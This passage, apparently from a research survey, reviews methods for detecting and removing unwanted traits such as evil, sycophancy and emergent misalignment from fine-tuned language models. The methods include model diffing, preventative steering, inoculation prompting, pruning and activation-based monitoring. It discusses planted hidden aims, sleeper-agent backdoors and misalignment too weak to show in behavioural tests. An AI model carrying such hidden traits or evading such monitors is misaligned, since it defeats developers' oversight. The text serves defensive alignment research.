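Deleting only the exclusive latents would leave behind whatever part of the unwanted change the shared latents carry, but deleting the shared latents too would damage abilities the model had before the update. Shportko and colleagues propose suppressing unwanted behaviour by setting exclusive latents to zero, but they did not test this, even for tool use. The gain of 65 points shows that amplifying one latent can bring out the behaviour, but, as with the sleeper agents, zeroing that latent might not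 remove it.

The study also concerns a skill in one small model. A value may be harder to contain, because the base model has reason to represent flattery or deceit already but little reason to represent an arbitrary template like a tool-call format.

### One dictionary for many models, and models that see

A crosscoder must be retrained for every pair of models. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, instead train one dictionary on a panel of four models and keep it fixed. To add a new model, they fit only a decoder that rebuilds its activations from the panel's latents, and then train a small sparse autoencoder on whatever the decoder fails to rebuild. They look for anything unusual in this leftover part.

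Wu and Che tested it by giving Mistral and Qwen models hidden aims, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. The latent for the planted aim ranked first in the leftover part. Steering against the top six directions while the model wrote its answers reduced the behaviour from 100% of test prompts to none. They warn that the answers can become generic, and they regard the result as a diagnosis more than a finished remedy. On the matched control prompts, the planted behaviour was absent both before and after steering, which is little evidence about other side effects. A fixed panel can also miss faults that its models share. If every model on the panel is sycophantic, a new model's sycophancy will look normal.

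The best evidence that a diff can make removal more selective comes from models that process images. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) adapted a language model's sparse autoencoder to the version trained on images. This method resembles stage-wise diffing and does not use crosscoders. They selected latents that had rotated and were active on visual input, then chose those most closely tied to a particular task and deleted their directions from the activations one at a time.

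In Google's PaliGemma 2, deleting latents for spatial relations lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 12.3 points on average and accuracy on general image questions by 0.1. When Batra and colleagues chose latents by the task alone, without the diff, spatial accuracy fell by slightly more, but general accuracy fell by about 25 points. They also tested latents tied to unsafe answers. Deleting the best latent for each of six categories of harm lowered the success rate of attacks by 18 to 28 points and changed results on the general test and on a set of harmless requests by at most one point. For a minority of the candidate latents, deletion made the model's output collapse instead of making the model refuse, and the researchers had to filter those latents out afterwards.

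## What preventative steering does to the training signal (April 2026)

Preventative steering and inoculation prompting both add an unwanted trait during training to stop the model from learning it, which looks self-defeating. Researchers usually explain the two methods the same way, and Anthropic's alignment blog calls preventative steering a variant of inoculation prompting.

In an April 2026 paper, revised that November, Grant and colleagues tested whether preventative steering and inoculation prompting work alike. Most of their experiments used the evil data from their test on Qwen2.5-7B. In that test, adding the evil vector with ε = 2 lowered the final evil score from 91.7 to 33.3, and giving each example one of three inoculation prompts at random lowered it to 31.6. The methods look interchangeable from these scores alone. Grant and colleagues chose these settings because both methods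 then interfered about equally with a harmless habit in the data, writing in capitals.

### Measuring the push on an activation

Training changes the weights to reduce the loss L. For the activation h_t at token t, the direction

g_t = −∂L/∂h_t

is the one in which a small change to h_t would reduce the loss fastest. Grant and colleagues took the cosine similarity between g_t and the persona vector v and averaged it over tokens. If the average is positive, training tends to amplify the trait. If it is negative, training tends to weaken it.

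Suppose an activation has only two dimensions, evil and formality, so v = (1, 0). The model's activation is (0, 0), and the loss on a training answer is half the squared distance from (3, 1), which makes g = (3, 1) − h. There are three cases:

- With no vector, g is (3, 1) and its cosine with v is 0.95, so training makes the model more evil.
- Adding 3v moves the activation to (3, 0). Now g is (0, 1) and the cosine is 0.
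- Adding 5v moves it to (5, 0). Now g is (−2, 1) and the cosine is −0.89, so training makes the model less evil.

The push towards formality is the same in all three cases, as users of the method hope, but this depends on the two directions being at right angles.

In the original Qwen model, the average cosine on the evil data was +0.0122. The inoculation prompts brought it close to zero, at +0.0023, and steering with the vector made it negative, at −0.0214. These values are small, but training repeats the effect over thousands of examples.

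However, training can only change activations indirectly, through the weights, and each weight change affects the activations at every token. To test whether the measurement was still predictive, Grant and colleagues ran a single training step on each of 100 evil examples and measured how the activations at layer 20 changed with the vector or prompt removed. Compared with an ordinary step, the step with the vector turned the change away from the evil direction in all 100 cases, and the step with the prompts did so in 93.

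The difference remained after full training. Ordinary training raised the model's reading along the evil direction by 5.7, and training with inoculation prompts raised it by 2.2. Preventative steering lowered it by 7.0, so on this measure the trained model was less evil than the original.

The vector also reversed the sign in Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, while a random vector of the same length did not. But the size of the reversal poorly predicted how well the vector protected a model. Llama had the largest reversal but a final evil score of 55.8, compared with 42.2 for Qwen3-4B, whose reversal was considerably smaller.

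### Whether any cue would do

Riché and Warncke's work on inoculation suggests a simpler explanation for both methods. The model might learn to show the trait only when the prompt or vector from training is present. If so, any distinctive cue should work.

Random and sycophancy vectors failed to protect the model against evil, which is evidence against this. Arbitrary prompts also failed. On a version of the evil data written in capitals, neutral instructions and irrelevant facts, such as the speed of light, left at least 92% of the evil score across several training recipes, lengths of training and numbers of prompts.

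Prompts about a different trait gave mixed results. One sycophancy prompt left only 55% of the evil score, while another left 92% and a set of three left 96%. For vectors, the gradient gives some indication of the effect on a different trait. The evil vector reversed the push along both the evil and sycophancy directions, and at a strength of 5 it lowered sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2. The sycophancy vector barely reversed the push along the evil direction and left an evil score of 81.4 at the same strength.

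However, much of the trait that remained after preventative steering or inoculation was tied to the training context. The main experiments used the same system prompt in training and testing. When Grant and colleagues tested with Qwen's default system prompt instead, the evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 after preventative steering and from 31.6 to 1.2 after inoculation, but by only 6.7 points after ordinary training. A developer who tested only with the default prompt would have thought both methods nearly perfect. Grant and colleagues therefore rule out an arbitrary cue as the explanation but leave open some role for association.

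With inoculation, that association can be quite specific. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the inoculation prompt told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have. The trained models never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, or with one that left out either "well-known" or "20th-century". They claimed to be Hitler 90% of the time with the full prompt, and close paraphrases also elicited the claim. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* is consistent with this. Similarity in hidden states predicted which prompts would revive a trait better than similarity in wording or meaning did, though the evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

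### Reversing and removing the push

So far the reversed gradient might only accompany the protection without causing it. To test this, Grant and colleagues altered the gradient during training. With v scaled to length one and s = g·v, they replaced g in one of three ways:

- Weakening the trait: g − sv − |s|v, which makes the part along v negative or zero.
- Amplifying the trait: g − sv + |s|v, which makes it positive or zero.
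- Removing the push: g − sv, which deletes that part.

In the two-dimensional example, these turn (3, 1) into (−3, 1), (3, 1) and (0, 1). Grant and colleagues applied them at every layer during one pass through the evil data. The table gives the final evil scores.

| Protection during training | Gradient unaltered | Forced to weaken the trait | Forced to amplify it | Push removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
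| None | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Preventative steering | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Inoculation prompts | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

The sign of the push matters. Forcing it to weaken the trait prevented the model from learning evil even without a vector or prompt, while forcing it to strengthen the trait made both methods fail. The same manipulations along a random direction hardly changed the model trained with neither method. Forcing the push to strengthen the trait even made a model evil on harmless training data, with a final score of 97.7, although its answers became much less coherent.

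The last column is more surprising. Removing the push did nothing to stop ordinary training from teaching the trait, presumably because the model can learn evil through other directions. Inoculation therefore can't work just by reducing the push along this direction to near zero, and it worked equally well with the push removed. Preventative steering lost some of its effect but still kept the score at less than half the unprotected level, so it must also work partly by other means.

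The overall change in the gradient supports the same conclusion. Grant and colleagues estimate that at most about 8% of the squared change caused by the persona vector lay along the vector itself. They therefore call the reversal one effect of the method, not a complete account of it.

Inoculation remains harder to explain. Grant and colleagues measured the average shift that the prompts caused in each layer's activations, then added those shifts as steering vectors. This steering protected the model, which had an evil score of 13.0. But its gradients had an average cosine similarity of only 0.43 with the gradients under the prompts, compared with 0.67 for ordinary training. Inoculation is therefore not equivalent to this kind of steering. A closer imitation may be possible, since adding the full shift again at every layer can compound it.

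The forced gradients also show that a low trait score can mean the model is broken. When Grant and colleagues kept forcing the push against evil for three passes through the data, the reading along the evil direction fell from −22.8 to −859.8, and the evil score was zero because the model produced gibberish. Steering at a strength of 100 had the same result. At the normal strength, the reading settled at about −30 because the reversed push faded as the weights came to offset the vector.

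### Prompts lower the loss, but vectors need not

If a prompt or vector makes evil answers less surprising, it should lower the loss on them. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) formalises this idea as explaining away. Let π₀(y | x, C) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x in context C. An inoculation prompt changes the context from C₀ to C_s and raises the log probability of the answer by

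A = log π₀(y | x, C_s) − log π₀(y | x, C₀).

If training favours answers according to a target distribution q, the change left for the weights to learn is proportional to log q(y | x) − log π₀(y | x, C). The prompt reduces this difference by A. For example, suppose q gives an evil answer a probability of 1 in 100, while the original model gives it 1 in a million. The difference is log 10,000, or about 9.2. If the prompt raises the model's probability to 1 in 1,000, the difference falls to log 10, or about 2.3, leaving much less for the weights to learn.

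Inoculation prompts lowered the loss in the experiments by Grant and colleagues. In Qwen2.5-7B, vectors lowered it only at low strengths, and the loss was rising again at the strengths that gave good protection. Among the other models compared, the vector raised the loss by 0.39 in Qwen2.5-14B and 3.73 in Llama, but lowered it by 0.11 in Qwen3-4B. The vector reduced the evil score in all three, so a vector can protect a model without making the training data easier to predict.

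The loss and the gradient are closely related. Since steering adds εv at every token, the chain rule gives

dL/dε = −Σ g_t·v.

While the total push favours the trait, adding a little more of the vector lowers the loss. The loss is lowest where the push is zero and rises once the push reverses. In the two-dimensional example, the loss is 5 with no vector, 0.5 with 3v, 2.5 with 5v and 8.5 with 7v. Across 44 combinations of vectors, data and prompts, the average cosine changed sign close to the loss minimum, typically within 0.18 in ε. Grant and colleagues therefore suggest that the change in loss and the change in gradient may be two descriptions of the same training signal.

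The usual explanation is that the vector supplies the trait, so training doesn't have to. That explanation therefore holds only for a weak vector, which reduces training's push toward the trait to zero. With the evil vector, the push reached zero at a strength of about 0.56, well below the 2 used in most of the experiments.

### Removing a trait the model already has

The two methods differ most when a developer discovers a trait only after an earlier update has taught it, which can happen in continual training. Grant and colleagues trained the model on evil data without protection, which gave it a score of 91.7, and then trained it on the same data again. Compared with ordinary training in the second round, preventative steering lowered the score by 61.0 points and inoculation with three prompts lowered it by 0.7.

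Stronger steering removed more of the trait, from 8.9 points at ε = 0.5 to 88.4 at ε = 9, but the strongest setting also kept models from learning a harmless habit. At each strength where a comparison was possible, the model's final score was within 2.8 points of what it would have been if the model had started without the trait. Changing the number of inoculation prompts made little difference, and no set of one to ten lowered the score by more than 1.6 points.

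One possible reason is that once the model is evil, it already assigns evil answers high probability, so a prompt can reduce the loss only slightly. But a vector adds a push however probable the data already is under the model.

Earlier research had reported that inoculation-style training could reduce a trait below its starting level. Much of the disagreement comes from the number of prompts, since those experiments used one fixed prompt rather than a varied set. One prompt is far more effective at preventing evil, with a final evil score of 1.7, compared with 31.6 for three prompts and 75.7 for ten. The gradient at a single step doesn't explain this, and Grant and colleagues suspect that repeating the same prompt across steps matters.

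Single prompts also removed some of an existing trait when it was less firmly established. The table shows evil scores after a second round of training on evil data, for models with less extreme starting levels. The single-prompt column is an average over six prompts.

| Earlier evil training | Starting score | Ordinary training | Three prompts | One fixed prompt | Preventative steering, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
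| 439 steps | 34.3 | 30.3 | 29.9 | 25.5 | 2.1 |
| 146 steps | 41.3 | 32.5 | 26.3 | 23.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 steps | 35.0 | 32.7 | 28.4 | 22.3 | 2.1 |

A fixed prompt beat ordinary training by 4.8 points in the first row and by 8.7 and 10.4 in the other two. That fits the idea that inoculation works better before the trait has become unsurprising, although the random seeds also differed between runs. Preventative steering removed nearly all of the trait every time.

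GPT-4.1-mini assigned these scores. Their absolute values depend on the judge, but the rankings are more reliable. When Llama-3.3-70B rescored 192,000 answers, none of the 5,005 significant differences that could be checked became significant in the opposite direction.

Removal also worked for some other traits. Steering lowered a learned habit of talking like a pirate from 87.9 to 12.9, while the inoculation prompts left it at 80.2. Steering failed to remove hallucination. It also did little to prevent that trait, which scored 86.0 at ε = 9 compared with 99.3 after ordinary training. Chen and Arditi had more success against hallucination, but they steered every layer and trained on new facts instead of answers chosen to show the trait. Steering reduced optimism too much, leaving a score of 72.1, below the original model's 77.7.

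Preventative steering may also leave a model more vulnerable to the next update. In the evil experiment, Grant and colleagues removed the vector from the finished model and measured how strongly the training data pushed it towards evil. The average cosine was +0.0308, compared with +0.0122 before training. A later update on similar answers without the vector might therefore push the model towards evil harder than training had pushed the original, though they did not run that second update.

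## Why a value change and a useful skill can arrive in the same update (2025 to 2026)

Preventative steering kept Qwen2.5-7B from learning most of an evil trait, but the evil answers in that experiment taught the model nothing useful. Most updates do teach something useful, and an intervention against a trait may then damage the skill. This entanglement can arise in three places:

- The data, if the same examples teach both. When Riché and colleagues trained models on dangerous advice in French, every answer taught the language along with the recklessness, so no filter could have kept one without the other.
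- The solution that training finds, if one internal change produces both the trait and the skill, even though separate changes would also have fitted the data.
- The measuring tool, if the direction that stands for the trait also picks up the skill. Deleting that direction then harms the skill even if the model represents the two separately.

A developer who can tell apart the reasons a value change and a useful skill arrive together knows whether to change the data, the training objective or the measurement. One of these reasons can hold without the others. For instance, new facts and extra hallucination came from the same examples, but steering during training still largely separated them.

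### Teaching misbehaviour on one subject only

A model trained on bad medical advice usually becomes misaligned in general, not just when it answers medical questions. Turner, Soligo and colleagues investigated why in a forum post, *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*. After they trained a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, it gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

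Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when only one training example in six was bad. Diluting the bad advice 1:12 eliminated the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

The researchers succeeded by adding a term to the training loss:

L = L_medical + λ·KL,

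where KL measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's on examples from other fields, such as finance. This model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and never gave a misaligned answer to the general questions. A narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it.

To find out why training tends toward the broad solution, Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained narrow and broad versions of three kinds of update: a single steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter. They rescaled each learned change and measured the training loss at each size. The narrow changes usually had to be larger to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than that of the broad changes. The researchers then replaced each learned change x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is noise at right angles to x. The narrow changes deteriorated faster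 as ε grew.

Finally, they removed the KL penalty from the narrow models and continued training. Both the steering vector and the adapters drifted back to broad misalignment. In continual training, a separation enforced during one update may therefore be lost in the next update on similar data.

A weak penalty could also leave misalignment that a purely behavioural check would miss. Some models trained with a small λ gave no misaligned answers at first, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the change that training had made. These models had learned the broad direction too weakly to affect the initial test results.

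A model misaligned about everything fits the medical data better than one misaligned only about medicine, which seems odd. One of the researchers suggested in the comments on the post that a narrow model first has to recognise a medical question, and that the training loss penalises occasional failures heavily. If the broad model always gave the next token of the training answer a probability of 0.5, its loss would be 0.69. If the narrow model gave that token 0.6 in 95% of cases, but missed the medical context in the other 5% and gave it 0.001, its average loss would be 0.83, higher than the broad model's even though it did better in most cases. Another commenter doubted that a capable model would often fail to recognise a medical question, and the researchers had not yet tested the idea.

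Zhang and colleagues found signs that narrow training shifts a model's activations in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. Using 128 directions taken from the shifts on the training prompts, they reconstructed the shifts on the test prompts with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. Some of the shared shift could be a change in tone or format, so this result doesn't show how much of it concerned values. Rao and colleagues are more sceptical, having found only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature.

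### Varying the learning schedule

If the broad solution is merely the easiest to reach, training differently might lead to a better one. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, which control how far the weights move at each step. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, some restarted it partway through, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. The researchers then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest alignment gap among those pairs.

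The largest gap was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on 24 standard questions, but it shrank to about 4 points on 200 general questions and about 2 points on 320 questions about harmful subjects, so most of the original gap was probably noise from a small test. The researchers found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

These runs used one model, one dataset and only LoRA training. Many of the schedules produced similar loss curves, so the runs may not have explored very different solutions. Changing the schedule also leaves the loss function unchanged, whereas the KL penalty changed which solution had the lowest loss. A developer who wants a narrow solution should probably change the objective instead of trying more schedules.

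### Projecting a trait out of a skill's gradient

A simple calculation shows how much an overlap between a trait and a skill can cost. Suppose the trait is a single direction v of length one, and g, in the same space, is the direction in which the skill's loss falls fastest. Let c be the cosine between them. Projecting the trait out of the update leaves

g − (g·v)v.

For a small step size η, an ordinary step lowers the skill's loss by about η‖g‖². The projected step lowers it by

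η g·[g − (g·v)v] = η‖g‖²(1 − c²).

Projecting out the trait direction therefore keeps 1 − c² of the first-order gain, which is 91% when c = 0.3 but only 19% when c = 0.9. Lengthening the projected step to match the original recovers part of the loss, raising the share to √(1 − c²), or 95% and 44% respectively.

Small overlaps can add up when a trait has several directions. If ten orthogonal directions each have a cosine of 0.3 with the skill's gradient, projecting out all ten removes 10 × 0.3², or 90%, of the gain. A researcher who adds directions to make sure they capture the whole trait may block most of the skill.

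The calculation also can't show why a cosine is high. The model may use one change for both the trait and the skill, or v may be a poor estimate that mixes the trait with something the skill needs. In the second case, removing a more accurate v would do less damage to the skill.

### Curvature, rerouting and the two spaces

The formula describes a single small step, while training takes thousands. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that an update can start at right angles to the directions that matter for safety and still bend towards them. For example, suppose the fine-tuning loss is

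L = −x − xy,

where x moves the weights towards the skill and y moves them towards harm. At x = y = 0, the gradient has no component along y, so there is nothing to project out. Once training has increased x, however, increasing y lowers the loss too. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2. Doubling t from 0.1 to 0.2 raises y from 0.005 to 0.02. If harm grows with the square of y, it is now 16 times as large.

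Projecting y out at every step would solve the problem in this example. In a real model, the sensitive directions can rotate as the weights change, so a projection based on the original model gradually becomes outdated. Springer and colleagues prove that, early in training, harm grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, as in the example, if safety depends on a few sharply curved directions and the fine-tuning loss curves towards them. They also assume that the original model is perfectly optimised for safety, although they say weaker conditions would be enough.

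Their experiments support only part of this theory. They confirmed that sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions, and built a score for how much an update overlaps with those directions. After full fine-tuning of two small models, the score mostly separated datasets that damaged safety from harmless ones, but it did not clearly track harm under LoRA. They could not measure the curvature term because it takes too much computation. Curvature therefore remains a plausible but undemonstrated explanation for lost safety.

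When a projection blocks a change along one direction, training can still produce that change through other directions. Grant and colleagues removed the push along the evil direction at every layer, and the model still became almost as evil as before. Later training steps may also use other directions to recover the part of the skill that the first step lost. 1 − c² can therefore overstate both the protection against the trait and the damage to the skill.

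The formula further assumes that the skill and the trait lie in the same space, whereas a persona vector is a direction in activations and an update is a change in weights. For a layer that computes Wx, one token contributes g xᵀ to the direction in which training moves W, where x is the layer's input and g is the desired change in its output. Suppose a skill and a trait both require the same output change g, but on inputs x₁ and x₂. The overlap between their weight changes is

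(g·g)(x₁·x₂).

If the inputs for the skill and the trait are at right angles, their overlap is zero, and separate weight changes can teach each one even though both changes move the outputs in exactly the same direction. The two can't be separated this way when they appear on the same inputs.

Zhou and Xie (2026), in *Fora*, use the input side to protect an existing ability. They run the model on examples of that ability, find the main directions Q of each layer's input activations, and multiply the trainable part of the update by I − QQᵀ, so that this part has no effect on inputs within those directions. They tested this by teaching Qwen3-1.7B a language-parsing task while trying to preserve its translation ability. A measure of translation error rose from 4.35 to 4.39 with their method, and to 4.86 when the largest directions of the weight matrix were protected instead. Both methods reached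 the same accuracy on the new task.

So the choice of basis matters a lot, at least for abilities in a small model. Extending the method to values would require finding input directions that the model's values depend on but the new skill doesn't. That seems hard for a trait such as honesty, which should apply to nearly every question, including those that teach the skill.

### Taking an update apart by its weights

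Task-vector subtraction, an early method for removing a behaviour from a model's weights, can also target a trait. The developer trains a separate copy of the model to show the trait, then subtracts that copy's weight update from the model. This needs no persona vector, but it removes everything the trait data taught, which may also include a subject or a writing style. If the useful update changed the same weights in the same way, the subtraction undoes those changes too.

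A developer with only the checkpoints from before and after the update can scale down the weight change Δ by using θ_before + αΔ, with α between 0 and 1, but this shrinks the skill and the damage together. Other methods drop individual entries of Δ, such as the smallest ones. Abro and Tahir (2026) argue in *Spectral Unforgetting* that dropping entries can't cleanly separate the skill from the damage, because the entries that carry the new task and those that damage older abilities are interleaved in size, sign and position.

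They found the two easier to separate after splitting each matrix's update into components ordered by size, or singular value. A few components are large, while the rest resemble random noise. Their method, DG-Hard, keeps the large components and deletes the others. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median singular value, so with a median of 0.01 it would keep components above roughly 0.029. The method needs no data or further training.

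Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each and tested all 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. In one severe case, Qwen3.5-4B's score on school maths problems fell from 93.0% to 1.1% after medical training. They also counted the benchmarks that improved as a side effect of fine-tuning, since a full rollback would lose those gains.

| Method | Damage recovered | Side gains kept | Accuracy on the new task kept |
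|---|---|---|---|
| DG-Hard | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |
| Shrinking the whole update | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% |
| Dropping entries by a forgetting score | 86.9% | −6.2% | 77.8% |

The negative figure means the benchmark scores ended below their level before fine-tuning. DG-Hard had the best balance overall, but most of its advantage came from Qwen. On Llama-3.2-3B, shrinking the whole update won four of the seven tasks and tied on two.

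These results mainly concern capabilities, but Abro and Tahir also tested safety on six of the models, using fine-tuning data that contained nothing harmful. Llama's rate of refusing harmful requests fell from 88% to 75.5% after training on a reasoning task, and the filter brought it back to 84%. One Qwen model's rate of refusing safe requests rose from 2.8% to 15.6%, and the filter reduced it to 4%. After medical training, however, Qwen's rate of refusing harmful requests rose from 95% to 99.5%, and the filter lowered it to 91.5%, below its original level.

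The method can remove a value change and keep the skill only if the change lies among the small, noise-like components and the skill among the large ones. This may be true when ordinary training weakens a safeguard by accident. It is unlikely when training consistently rewards the trait, as it might if users preferred flattering answers, because the trait would then be part of the strong signal that the filter keeps. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found that the largest component of an update, the one DG-Hard is least likely to delete, isolated implanted behaviours. Abro and Tahir also acknowledge that the filter can fail when the useful signal is spread over many small components.

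### Setting aside weights for later removal

Another approach is to decide where the model will store something before it learns it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, introduced Selective Gradient Masking in December 2025. It reserves some attention heads and MLP units in every layer for knowledge that the developer may want to delete, and treats training examples according to their labels:

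- On examples of the unwanted knowledge, the whole model makes the prediction, but training changes only the reserved weights.
- On examples known to be safe, the model works with the reserved weights set to zero, so it learns to manage without them.
- On unlabelled examples, training proceeds normally and can change any weight.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. Unlabelled examples of the unwanted knowledge also changed mainly the reserved weights, because the model already stored related material there. This makes the method more tolerant of labelling errors than filtering, where every example the filter misses can change any of the model's weights.

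Shilov and colleagues used it to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter bilingual model and biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general knowledge, the second model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data. Training took about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. The removal was also harder to reverse, since relearning biology took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million after a standard method for making a finished model forget.

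Languages and school subjects are easier to confine to reserved weights than values are, for two reasons. First, the developer must be able to label examples by whether they teach the trait. An answer that is both medically useful and overconfident has no suitable label, because sending it to the reserved weights would put the medical knowledge there too. Second, the rest of the model must not already be able to produce the trait. Shilov and colleagues controlled training from the beginning, but a developer updating a released model starts with weights that already represent flattery and deceit. Deleting the reserved weights would not remove those older representations. The inoculation adapter applies a similar idea to traits during fine-tuning, and it needs examples that show the trait without the skill.

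### Separable weights, and changes that may be the same

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, provide the best evidence that misalignment can be separated from what an update teaches. They score each weight W_ij by

W_ij · ∂L/∂W_ij,

where L is the model's loss on an unwanted answer. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.1, which means that setting it to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1. The weight therefore helps the model produce the answer. The researchers collect the weights with the most negative scores, leave out those that matter for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero.

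In experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers used unwanted answers from a model already trained on bad advice to choose which weights to prune from the original model. They then trained the pruned model on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Pruning reduced broad misalignment in every case, but the models still learned to give the narrow bad advice. Pruning weights chosen with one kind of advice often also reduced broad misalignment from another kind, while pruning random weights had no such effect. Nadaf had blocked both the broad and the narrow behaviour by deleting persona directions, so whether the two can be separated seems to depend more on what is deleted than on any necessary link between them.

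The result still concerns a narrow behaviour that nobody would want to keep. A related experiment by Orgad and colleagues suggests what side effects to expect. They sharply reduced models' ability to answer harmful requests by pruning at most 0.001% of the weights, or about 80,000 in a model with eight billion. General abilities mostly survived, but the models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions about finance. The same method could not separate factual knowledge from the model's other abilities. Harmful answers were also much less separable from useful abilities in base models than in models that had gone through alignment training. Earlier training may therefore affect whether a behaviour can be separated, through how it organises the model.

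Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They fine-tuned five small Llama and Qwen models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful answers. Different examples taught the skill and the harm, so the data was not entangled in the sense used here. To remove the harm, they projected the largest directions of the weight change from alignment training out of the new update.

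Removing the alignment directions reduced both maths accuracy and harmfulness. Maths accuracy fell faster than it did when random directions were removed, but harmfulness fell at only about the same rate. In a separate test, keeping only the part of an update that lay along the alignment directions made a maths update more useful, and a harmful update more harmful, than keeping only the part along random directions. Updates that taught safe behaviour and updates that taught harmful behaviour were never the most similar pair, though one might expect them to use the same directions in opposite ways.

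Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is deeply entangled with general learning. The evidence more directly supports a narrower claim that the largest directions of an alignment update strongly affect almost any behavior, so they are a poor measure of safety. Orgad and colleagues chose weights by their effect on particular answers instead of by how much they had changed earlier, which may be why they found a separation. A linear projection can fail even when a more selective intervention would work.

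If the skill and the value change are the same thing described in two ways, no choice of basis can separate them. Suppose a model answers a question only when it is at least 70% confident, and an update lowers this threshold to 50%. Assuming its confidence is accurate, on 100 questions where that confidence is between 50% and 70% and averages 60%, the model now gives 60 more correct answers and 40 more wrong ones. A benchmark that counts correct answers shows a gain in skill, while an honesty test shows more overclaiming. Restoring the old threshold removes both the gain and the overclaiming. To keep the 60 correct answers without the 40 wrong ones, the developer would have to teach the model to tell those questions apart, which would be a new skill.

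## Tracking traits across checkpoints and repeated updates (mid-2026)

A developer who cannot separate a value change from a useful skill may still want to know when the change happens, so they can stop training or go back to an earlier checkpoint. Testing behaviour at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, because the model has to write dozens of answers and a judge model has to grade them. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tried to replace most of this testing with a few readings of the model's activations.

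### Seven readings at every checkpoint

They chose seven traits before any training: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility (accepting correction from people). For each trait, they wrote five system prompts with instructions to show it and five with instructions to show its opposite. They combined each prompt with 30 questions, giving 150 activations for the trait and 150 for its opposite. The trait direction d_t is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one. Unlike a standard persona vector, it comes from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Extraction therefore takes little work, because nobody has to check whether the model complied, but the direction may reflect the instruction more than the behaviour.

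Every ten training steps, the model reads the same 115 prompts. They range from technical questions to a user who feels lonely, and none mentions the traits. Let h̄_k be the average activation over these prompts at checkpoint k, and h̄_0 the average before training. The change in trait t is

Δs_t = (h̄_k − h̄_0)·d_t.

Nghiem and colleagues divide each of the seven changes by the length of h̄_0, because activations in one model can be about 80 times as long as in another. The results make up the drift vector. For example, if the harmlessness reading falls from 12 to 9 and h̄_0 has length 20, the harmlessness entry is −0.15.

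To turn these seven numbers into an alarm, the researchers trained a small regression model for each language model to predict its rate of misaligned answers from the drift vector. They fine-tuned four open models with seven to nine billion parameters (a Llama, a Mistral, a Qwen and a Gemma) using LoRA on each of four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mostly harmless mixture that included some compliance with harmful requests, and school maths problems. This gave 624 checkpoints for calibration. Each checkpoint answered 72 test questions and was labelled dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers were misaligned. When all 72 answers were usable, five misaligned answers made a checkpoint dangerous and four did not, so some checkpoints must have been mislabelled by chance.

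### How often the alarm was right

The test used 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous, from 36 training runs on three other datasets. The best regressor was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It missed four dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%).

Nghiem and colleagues compared this with simpler signals, including a persona vector for "evil" that they extracted with the original recipe.

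| Signal | Regressor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| "Evil" persona vector | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| "Evil" persona vector | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% |
| Overall size of the shift in activations | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% |

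With a linear regressor, the single persona vector rarely missed a dangerous checkpoint, but it flagged a quarter of the safe ones as dangerous. The seven traits missed more dangerous checkpoints than the persona vector when both used a linear regressor, and did better only with regressors that can combine them nonlinearly. The choice of directions also mattered. Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

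Most of the seven traits were unnecessary. Tracking only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility was as accurate as tracking all seven, and honesty alone missed only 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints. But harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking together missed 63 of the 217, including every one in Llama. The ranking of traits by importance was barely correlated between models. The alarm is therefore little help in identifying which value has changed, and Nghiem and colleagues advise against treating the seven readings as separate measures of seven traits.

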